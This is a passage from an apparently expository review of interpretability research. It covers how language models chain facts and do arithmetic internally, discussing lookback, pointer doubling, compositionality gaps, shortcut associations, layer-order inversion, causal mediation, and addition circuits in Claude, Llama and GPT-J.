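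Another test used stories which state that one character can see what the other does. Changing whether Carla could see Bob should change what she believes about Bob's bottle. Patching the sentence about visibility had this effect in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens had it above layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. This is expected if the address was in one place and the pointer in the other, since patching only one would stop them from matching. The payload of this third lookback is less certain. It may be Bob's place in the order, but stories with only two characters are not enough to determine this.

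Hong and colleagues call the models that solve their logic problem "lazy" because the circuit mostly becomes active after the question. However, most of their experiments changed only the question, which cannot reveal work that the model does before reading it. In the stories, the model has to write its addresses before it reads the question. A model could therefore label the facts in advance and select among them only after reading the question.

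### Climbing a tree backwards

The logic problem and the stories need only a few lookups. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues studied longer chains in the small network that finds paths through trees. It has six layers with one attention head each. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. The network solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees not seen in training.

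The network works backwards from the goal because each node has only one parent but may have several children, so moving up involves no choices. In the first layer, attention copies each edge's parent to the token for its child, and copies the goal to the final position. In each later layer, a "deduction head" finds the edge whose child is the current node and copies that edge's parent. Because the first layer is used for preparation, the network can climb at most five edges this way.

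To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output in one layer with its output on a different tree. The two trees had to share only the node that the head should have reached at that layer. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance. The head's output seems to depend on nothing else about the tree, which is unusually strong evidence for a chain of separate intermediate results.

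For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths in register tokens, which are positions whose original contents are no longer needed. Suppose the final position has climbed from the goal G to C and then to B, while a register token has climbed from B to E and then to A. The paths share B, so copying the second path to the final position extends the first by two levels at once. Patching the register tokens after layer 4 had little or no effect for goals up to five edges away and a substantial effect for goals further off.

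If these methods do not reach far enough, the network makes an informed guess. Its last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a child with none is a dead end unless it is the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) considers a shallow transformer that gets around the limit by writing out the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it, using longer output instead of extra layers.

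### Joining links instead of following them

The register tokens point to a much faster method. Take a chain of eight links that runs from A through B, C, D, E, F, G and H to I. Following it one link at a time takes eight rounds. But suppose every letter has its own record of where it leads, and in each round every letter replaces its record with the record of the letter it currently leads to:

| | Record at A | Record at C | Record at E |
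|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F |
| After round 1 | C | E | G |
| After round 2 | E | G | I |
| After round 3 | I | – | – |

In round 1, A consults B, whose record is C. In round 2 it consults C, whose record has meanwhile become E. In round 3 it consults E, whose record has become I. If nextₘ(x) is the letter m links after x, each round applies

next₂ₘ(x) = nextₘ(nextₘ(x))

The distance doubles each round, so following k links takes about log₂ k rounds. Attention suits this method because it operates at all positions at once.

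Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can use it. In their task, one hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence and then to the letter after that. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second leads to "c". They constructed a transformer that makes k hops with

L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

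layers, each with a single head. Eight hops therefore need five layers, and sixteen need six. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds, no transformer of limited width can do much better, because the depth it needs must also grow in proportion to log k.

Training produced something similar. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. In the six-layer model, the first layer attended to the preceding letter. Heads in the next five layers attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, so the jumps grew with depth but did not exactly double. The evidence about the method is correlational because the researchers compared attention patterns with the theory but did not intervene on them. The sequences were short and used only four letters, which may have let the models take shortcuts.

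Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) report stronger evidence from a related task in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer networks to find the next step towards a goal in graphs with up to 41 nodes. They then altered individual attention weights and inputs to find which operations the output depended on. For each node, the networks built a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged some of these sets. This account explained almost all the examples they analysed, and did not fit an untrained network.

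The networks often merged smaller sets than the largest available, so their reach did not double at every layer. It did not need to, because the networks had more layers than the training problems required. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones. Learning also became much harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not solve this, so a method that needs few layers may still be hard to learn.

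In theory, the method can cover many steps with few layers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the longest chain that L layers can cover between roughly 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) steps, or 32 to 243 steps for six layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can check whether a goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before each move of a search. That is nine steps with six layers and 129 with ten. However, they designed this transformer themselves, and they note that large trained models appear to search by approximate rules of thumb.

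Joining also requires the links to be available in advance. In the table, the model has to connect C to E before it can use that connection for A. It can do this with facts in a prompt because each has its own position, where attention can combine it with others. A fact in the weights usually becomes available only when its subject does, so the model cannot work on the third link until it has finished the second. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on chains of stored facts looked entities up layer by layer. Changing the first entity mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities followed in order. The difference between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights might help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 managed longer chains when Greenblatt put the lookup tables in the prompt, although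 that experiment did not examine how the model used them.

A network that joins links has identifiable parts that work in a definite order, but these parts do not match the steps a person would write down. The record at A goes from B to C to E to I and never contains D, F, G or H. The step from D to E happens in the first round, when the network joins every pair of neighbouring links, and the same head may handle all of these pairs. If it does, ablating that head would stop the network from joining neighbouring links anywhere in the chain, rather than removing a single step.

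## Answers reached without a visible intermediate step

When a network joins the links of a reasoning chain in parallel, some intermediate results never appear. A model recalling facts from its weights may also skip the intermediate result. Claude's attribution graph has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which suggests such a skip, but the tracing method itself can create these connections. Determining whether models really skip steps requires other methods and tests on many more questions.

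### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

A language model can answer each step of a two-hop question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often this happens in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They wrote 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author to the author's birth year, or from a word to its antonym to the antonym's Spanish translation. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their final answers, then a new input, without stating the steps.

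The compositionality gap is the share of wrong final answers among the cases where the model gets each step right separately. In Llama 3 3B it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. Over four representative tasks, it fell from 72 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. Some of these failures may occur because the model does not recognise the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the 70-billion model's gap became much smaller.

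More recent models still often fail to combine facts they can recall individually. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), models including versions of Kimi and DeepSeek combined 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop chains from memory, but at most 12 per cent of four-hop chains. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models recalled nearly every fact in 20 chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate result, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. These errors suggest that the models worked through the steps in sequence but stopped after the first.

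The gap alone does not show which route a model takes when it succeeds, because a sequential route fails if the first step finishes too late, and a direct route fails if the model has no association between the subject and the answer, however well it knows the two facts. Distinguishing the routes requires examining the model's internal computation on questions it answers correctly.

### With and without a trace of the first step

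Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with the logit lens. They took the best rank that the intermediate result reached in the lens's list of words, across every layer and all the tokens from the input to the end of the prompt. Their score is one divided by this rank, so a score of 1 means that the intermediate result ranked first at least once, and a score below 0.1 means that it never entered the top ten.

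In Llama 3 3B, 82 per cent of the correct answers scored either at least 0.5 or below 0.1. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the high scorers compositional and the low scorers direct. They give only the combined figure, so it is unclear which kind was more common overall. The mix differed sharply between tasks. Nearly every answer giving a Spanish antonym showed a trace of the English antonym, while almost no answer giving a film director's year of birth showed a trace of the director. Scores for adding 100 and doubling the result were spread across the range. The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks with a stronger trace.

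The best predictor of the trace was geometric. Each input has a vector where it enters the model, and each answer has a vector that the model uses to score it at the end. In some tasks a single shift **b** takes one to the other:

answer vector ≈ input vector + **b**

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a shift for each task on 100 examples, using the kind of arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen", and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across tasks). The average over several models was similar. A model may be less likely to use two steps when one simple operation comes close to the answer. However, the correlation rests on only 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, three of which are the antonym task in different languages, and r² fell to 0.30 with another decoding method.

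Some of the "direct" answers were probably not direct, either. The researchers searched for the first token of each intermediate result, which for the director of *Cape Fear* would be something like "Martin". A model could represent Martin Scorsese without making "Martin" a likely next word, just as Claude passed along information about Tchaikovsky in a form that single-token vectors missed. For films, a simpler explanation than a memorised link is that the model may have guessed a plausible birth year from the period of the film. Such guesses would sometimes be right, and the analysis included only correct answers.

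A patching experiment provides some evidence for the distinction. Khandelwal and Pavlick ran the antonym task on a different word with German as the target language, then copied one activation from that run into the Spanish run, at the place where the intermediate result is usually clearest. The original answer lost nearly all its support, and the Spanish for the *other* word's antonym gained some. The German word gained slightly more, so the activation carried more information than the antonym alone. The effect was smaller in two tasks about companies and their products, but in those tasks it was larger for answers with a trace than for answers without one.

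*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model skipped the intermediate step when a test finds no trace of it. The paper tests models on two-hop questions after editing a fact, and checks whether the activation for the intermediate result looks more like the new entity or the old one. Under three editing methods, models correctly answered 36 to 45 per cent of the questions where the activation looked more like the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24 per cent of the rest. This difference favours the sequential route. But models still answered some of the remaining questions correctly, and an old association between subject and answer could not have produced the new answer. Some models had probably used the new entity in too few layers for the test to count it, or in a form the test could not detect.

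### Shortcuts from training text

The simplest way for a model to answer without an intermediate step is to use an association between words that appear together in its training text. To see how often a model could learn such an association, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 chains of two to four hops from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions designed for testing knowledge editing. They counted how often each chain's subject and final answer appeared together in Wikipedia, and found at least one such appearance for more than two thirds of the chains. "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appeared together 25,834 times, so a model could say where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters without identifying the manufacturer. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never appeared together, so Wikipedia provides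 no such shortcut for a question about the head of state of Rivers's country.

It is harder to establish whether models use such shortcuts. In GPT-J, Ju and colleagues compared the neurons that mattered for a multi-hop question with those that mattered for its single hops. The overlap was 2.89 per cent for chains whose first and last entities co-occurred more than ten times and 3.41 per cent for the others. Shortcuts would lower the overlap, but the difference is small, and the overlap is so low in both groups that the measure may not capture how the model combines facts at all.

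Knowledge editing gives a better test. If someone edits the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, a model that first identifies the country should now place the Games in Europe, whereas a model that takes a shortcut from the Games to the continent should still say Asia. Ju and colleagues attributed about 20 per cent of failures in multi-hop editing to shortcuts. A model can also keep giving the old answer because a higher layer holds an unedited copy of the fact. But the failures that Ju and colleagues attributed to shortcuts tended to involve subjects and answers that often appear together, which an unedited copy would not explain. Erasing the neurons they had linked to shortcuts also made such failures rarer.

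To remove the opportunity for shortcuts, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Pan and colleagues report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three without shortcuts. They also report that models built a representation of the intermediate result when they reasoned through it, but bypassed it on questions that invited a shortcut. The fall probably overstates the role of shortcuts somewhat, because pairs that never appear together also tend to involve obscure subjects, which models may find harder for other reasons.

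Invented facts avoid this problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models failed to combine two invented facts from separate training documents (for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing). They succeeded when both facts were in the same document. Putting the facts together therefore helps even when no text states the combined answer, perhaps because the model learns a link from Russ to Showing while training on the text about Hay.

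The models' success at combining an invented fact with a real one is good evidence that they do not always need earlier text linking the question to its answer. No such text could have linked a fictional Kevin, whose favourite programming language is Python, to Python's creator. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 per cent on questions that link unrelated facts, which is also difficult to explain by association.

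How a model reaches its answer seems to depend on its training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that answered up to 97 per cent of single-hop questions about a held-out group of people, yet almost never gave the birthday of a friend of someone in that group, even when they knew both the friend and the birthday. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) follows one network through training with the logit lens. At first, the answer became likely before the intermediate result had clearly formed, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorisation. Once the network could answer new combinations, the intermediate result was in place by layer 5 and the answer started to become more likely at layer 6.

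### When the answer appears first

If an early answer indicates memorisation in a small network, it might indicate a direct route in a large one. Liu and colleagues looked for early answers in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE questions of two to four hops. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. They then used Patchscopes, as Biran and colleagues had, to find the lowest layer at which each entity became readable.

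The table compares the average layers for the first intermediate result, at the last token of the subject's name, and the final answer, at the last token of the question.

| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First intermediate result | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
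| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

For four-hop questions in Llama, the answer came before the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts the idea that separate circuits carry out the steps in strict order. By the same comparison, the inversion does not occur in Llama at two hops or in GPT-J at any length, although in GPT-J the answer narrowly preceded the second intermediate result at three hops (5.05 against 5.24). The GPT-J averages are not very informative, since there were only 42 four-hop questions.

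The two columns refer to different tokens, but they can still be compared because information can reach the last token only from lower layers. An intermediate result that forms at layer 5 of the subject therefore cannot have produced an answer at layer 4 of the last token. This inference fails if the intermediate result was already present at a token in between, or at the subject in a form that Patchscopes could not decode. At the last token itself, the first intermediate result became readable only at layer 19.43 on average in these questions. That places it much further behind the answer, but this delay matters less because edits to Gemma changed the capital when made at the city's token and had little effect at the last token.

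The averages may also cover different questions, since each includes only the questions where its entity was readable. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the two layers within single questions in Llama. Both entities were readable in 116 four-hop questions, and in 69.8 per cent of these the answer was readable at a strictly earlier layer. The share was 46.0 per cent for three-hop questions and 37.2 per cent for two-hop questions. The increase with more hops is too large to be due to chance.

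This pattern could still be an accident of decoding. Liu and colleagues warn that activations from low layers make Patchscopes produce more or less random text, which often mentions well-known countries and cities. A single chance mention at layer 2 sets an entity's "earliest layer" to 2. If longer chains more often end in a country or a language, chance mentions would make inversion more common as chains get longer, however the model reached its answers. In four-hop Llama questions, all five entities from the subject to the answer first became readable at the subject token between layers 4.06 and 5.61 on average. Either chance mentions or a model that recalled all the entities at once would produce this clustering.

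Liu and colleagues tried to remove the noise by keeping only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. The four-hop inversion remained. With one version of the filter, the averages were 5.88 for the first intermediate result and 5.10 for the answer, but with the other they were nearly equal, at 5.93 and 5.76. The filter also would not reliably remove a chance mention of a country when the question is about countries. A better control would be to count how often wrong answers of the same type, such as other countries, become readable equally early.

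### Broad recall followed by selection

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that models recall broadly and then select. MLPs in the lower layers recall many facts related to the words so far, including some that belong to later hops. They do this at the subject, where successive layers add more facts, and again at later tokens, where more of the question is available. Attention in the higher layers then extracts the facts relevant to the answer. In the Dallas question, the final "is" might weakly activate Austin in a low layer just because the sentence contains both "capital" and "Dallas". Liu and colleagues compare this early signal to an intuition that can bias the final choice. They regard the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin as the most probable of several paths.

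Broad recall can still include the intermediate step. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, describe models that seem to work through several candidate intermediate answers at once. Asked for the first letter of the colour of a banana, a model activates "yellow", "brown" and "green" in its middle layers, and then "y", "b" and "g" in roughly the same proportions. They also studied 14 types of question about the countries where celebrities were born, such as what the country's calling code is. From about two thirds of the way up the layers, one linear map per question type predicted the scores of the possible answers from the activations of 117 country names, with an average R² above 0.5.

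The pattern also held for invented people, whose names the model could not have associated with any particular calling code. The model therefore seems to derive its answers from the candidate countries, although Shalev and colleagues did not test this with interventions. If they are right, the model has a sequential route in which each step handles a range of possibilities.

Liu and colleagues ran each question with noise added to the subject, copied single activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, copying low-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than copying those at the subject, and the difference grew with longer chains. In Llama, the activations at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than those at the subject.

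This fits poorly with the decoding results. In Llama the answer appears early, yet adding noise where it appears has little effect. In GPT-J the same noise has a large effect, but the averages show no clear inversion. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the early signal. If so, Llama mostly represents the early answer without relying on it. The GPT-J result is ambiguous too, because the noise changes all the information about the subject that has reached the last tokens, and an early answer would be only part of that information.

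### How much each route contributes

Liu and colleagues write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(every step succeeds) + P(direct) × P(answer by the direct route) + other routes

A transformer can run both the two-step chain and the direct route on every question, rather than choosing one. Both add to the same residual stream, so "Austin" receives part of its score through Texas and part directly from Dallas. It is still helpful to picture a model that takes one route per question. Suppose it takes the chain 70 per cent of the time and each of the two steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the direct route, taken otherwise, succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The model then answers correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 81 per cent.

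Models can answer multi-step questions much more accurately when they can use both the prompt and memory than when they can use only one. On the six-hop questions in *ImplicitHop*, models answered 4 to 29 per cent correctly when they could rely only on facts in the prompt, and 2 to 6 per cent when they could rely only on memory. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so they could use both, they answered 36 to 71 per cent correctly. Memory might have supplied direct associations or made each link easier to find, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish the two.

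Causal mediation analysis is a way to separate the routes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies it to language models, with a neuron or attention head as the "mediator" between input and output. For the Dallas question the mediator would be the model's representation of the state. The natural direct effect is what happens when the city changes to Oakland but the state is held at Texas. The natural indirect effect is what happens when the city stays Dallas but the state takes the value it would have had for Oakland. Suppose that Austin's score minus Sacramento's comes out as follows:

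| | State held at Texas | State held at California |
|---|---|---|
| City is Dallas | 6 | −2 |
| City is Oakland | 3 | −5 |

Changing both lowers the difference by 11. Changing only the city lowers it by 3, and changing only the state lowers it by 8, so the direct route accounts for 3/11, or 27 per cent, of the total effect. But this share depends on the scale. If Austin and Sacramento are the only options, changing only the city lowers Austin's probability from 99.8 to 95.3 per cent, and the direct route seems to account for less than 5 per cent of the total effect. The two effects also do not add up to the total on this scale. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that they are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models.

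The swap experiments in Claude and Gemma, the strongest evidence against a purely direct account, correspond to the top row of this table. They changed the state but not the city, often using a stronger signal than the model itself would produce. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies mediation analysis to puzzles that lead from a university to its country to the capital, and also measures indirect effects. To measure how much the direct route contributes, researchers would also have to change the city while holding the state fixed.

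Holding the state fixed is difficult because the model may represent it at several tokens and layers. If the experimenters hold some copies at Texas and miss another, the missed copy will switch to California and its influence will look like a direct effect, which tends to make the direct route seem stronger than it is. Comparing questions could help expose this error, because an effect that comes from associations in the training text should be large for Fanta and Atlanta and close to zero for Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump.

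## Arithmetic: steps in sequence, each computed in parallel pieces

Addition is easier to study than factual recall, because an experimenter can test every pair of two-digit numbers and knows exactly what each step should produce. The earlier example of Claude going from 21 to 42 to 49 shows that arithmetic steps can run in sequence, but not how a model carries out each step. Researchers have found that a single addition involves several computations running in parallel, each of which determines only part of the answer.

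### Two paths from 36 + 59 to 95

In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on "36+59=", the computation splits at the equals sign. One path estimates the sum, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. These two paths meet near the output, and 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate only has to be within about 5 of the true sum, and the model does not need to carry a 1 because the estimate is based on both whole numbers. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

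To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features, as in the Dallas study. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern is not perfect, since suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The changed answers are again better evidence than the changes in other features.

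The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A feature that detected every sum equal to 5, using only separate information about the two numbers, would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But its input totals for those two problems add up to the same amount as its input totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these must also pass the threshold, though neither equals 5. Even one addition therefore takes a short sequence of steps, with an intermediate stage between reading the numbers and recognising their sum.

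Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95. It described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Their graph of how Claude produced the answer in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, including the estimate and the lookup. The model does combine the 6 with the 9, as Claude said, but Claude made up the carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in text but learns to do sums through a separate process.

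The lookup feature also fits the *reuse* prediction better than anything in the Dallas study. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs, and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the next token should be 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998. The feature can also serve as one step in a longer problem, though the only evidence for this is the graph for (4 + 5) × 3. There, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9" but also feed features that use 9 to reach 27, and features that recognise the type of expression favour the second use.

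### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found similar pieces in individual neurons. It examined four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs from layer 16 upwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operator are unique to that operator.

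Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. They sorted the heuristics into five types:

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | First number is even |
| Pattern | The digits fit a template | 1 in the hundreds place, 2 in the units |
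| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Promotes 0 in subtraction |
| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated values (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

A few heuristics together can determine an answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, another results from 130 to 160, a third even results, and a fourth results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, the correct answer, meets all four conditions.

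Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because they tried many ranges, remainders and templates, and a neuron had to match a rule on only 60 per cent of the relevant problems. Ablation is a better test. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems where it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. The drop was not larger partly because the model uses several heuristics on each problem. Ablating neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than ablating as many neurons from irrelevant ones. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

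Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings in Claude broadly consistent with this, and also describe how the heuristics feed into one another.

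### Numbers on a helix

A different picture emerges from the way models represent the numbers. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three open models store a number a from 0 to 99 approximately as

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine numbers, and the fitted matrix C maps them into the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, which repeats each time a increases by T. The first entry, a itself, stretches these circles along a line, which makes the shape a kind of helix.

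To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59:

| Period of dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 hundredths of a turn |

The last dial would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the period-10 dial. A rough reading of the last dial and an accurate reading of the period-10 dial together identify 95, much as the estimate and the last digit do in Claude. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that combining dials protects against noise. They tried adding along a straight line fitted to GPT-J's number representations. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this method got less than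 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

The researchers tested how much of the computation the helix explains by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patching in either the real activation for the right number or the helix fitted to it. At the best layer, the real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much, and nine dimensions chosen by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, raised it by 6.13. The helix did less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it had 66 per cent of the real activation's effect, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

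Later parts of GPT-J work in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With all but about 1 per cent of the neurons held at their averages, the model could still solve 80 per cent of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

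The rotation itself is the weak point. Adding angles requires something like

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation anywhere in the model. They showed that helices for a and b go in and a helix for a + b comes out, which is also what would happen if a large table converted one into the other. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

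GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it handling coarse and fine information separately. Of its wrong numerical answers, 73.6 per cent were off by exactly 10, so the last digit was right but the size was wrong. Failed carrying does not seem to explain these errors, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise when the model converts the helix into an answer.

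### Separate neurons for separate digits

In a third account, models split the work by decimal place. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, gave models three-digit sums with no carrying, such as 347 + 231. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 produce the answer, 578, as a single token, so the output format doesn't require them to treat its digits separately. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity distinguished one pair of digits from another at a given place. They then copied the activations of the neurons for the units place from the run on 261 + 512 (773) into the run on 347 + 231. The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed.

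The table gives how often an edit changed the addition answer in just the intended digit:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates come from the best of several cut-offs for including neurons in each group, and the edits sometimes affected other digits too. In Llama 3 8B, exchanging the units group raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of an answer with a changed tens digit by 11 points. Together, the groups contained an average of 60.3 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5 per cent. The two methods select neurons by different criteria. A neuron can track the last digits closely without affecting the answer, so many of the neurons in Baeumel and colleagues'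 groups may contribute little.

Carrying seems to happen outside the units group. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the group passed on the 2 but not the carried 1. In Claude, the estimate of the sum would supply the missing ten, but an estimate accurate to within 5 is little help with very long numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues, who found that errors in long additions, such as ten-digit ones, tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary.

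The digit groups also depend on what the model has to write next. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds group, a tens group that was prominent only in layers 28 to 31, and no units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens group checks for a carry.

### Why a rotation can look like a lookup table

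Attribution graphs of addition show lookup entries, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find a helix. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference by the transcoders used to build the graphs. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in an activation but not its geometry, so the transcoder can "shatter" a continuous shape into pieces.

Describing a position on a circle takes two numbers, and both are nearly always active. Because training penalises active features, giving each stretch of the circle its own feature can lower the training loss, since only one or two features are then active at a time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features much as transcoders do, could slightly lower their total loss in a toy example by tiling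 a circle with many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar tiling of the shape on which a model represents years. Each feature covered a short, overlapping stretch, and only the whole group captured the full shape.

If a model represents each number in an addition as a position on a circle, a feature that covers 6 on one circle and 9 on the other is a lookup entry for 6 plus 9. The lookup table in Claude could therefore be a description, in discrete pieces, of a continuous computation.

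The separate pieces are unlikely to be only an artefact of the transcoder, because Nikankin and colleagues found range and remainder rules in the models' own neurons without using one. Ameisen and colleagues also point to important features that a periodic representation cannot easily describe, such as one for numbers that start with 95. But they concede that some of their less important, roughly periodic features may be artefacts of such a representation.

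### Rivals, or one mechanism at several levels

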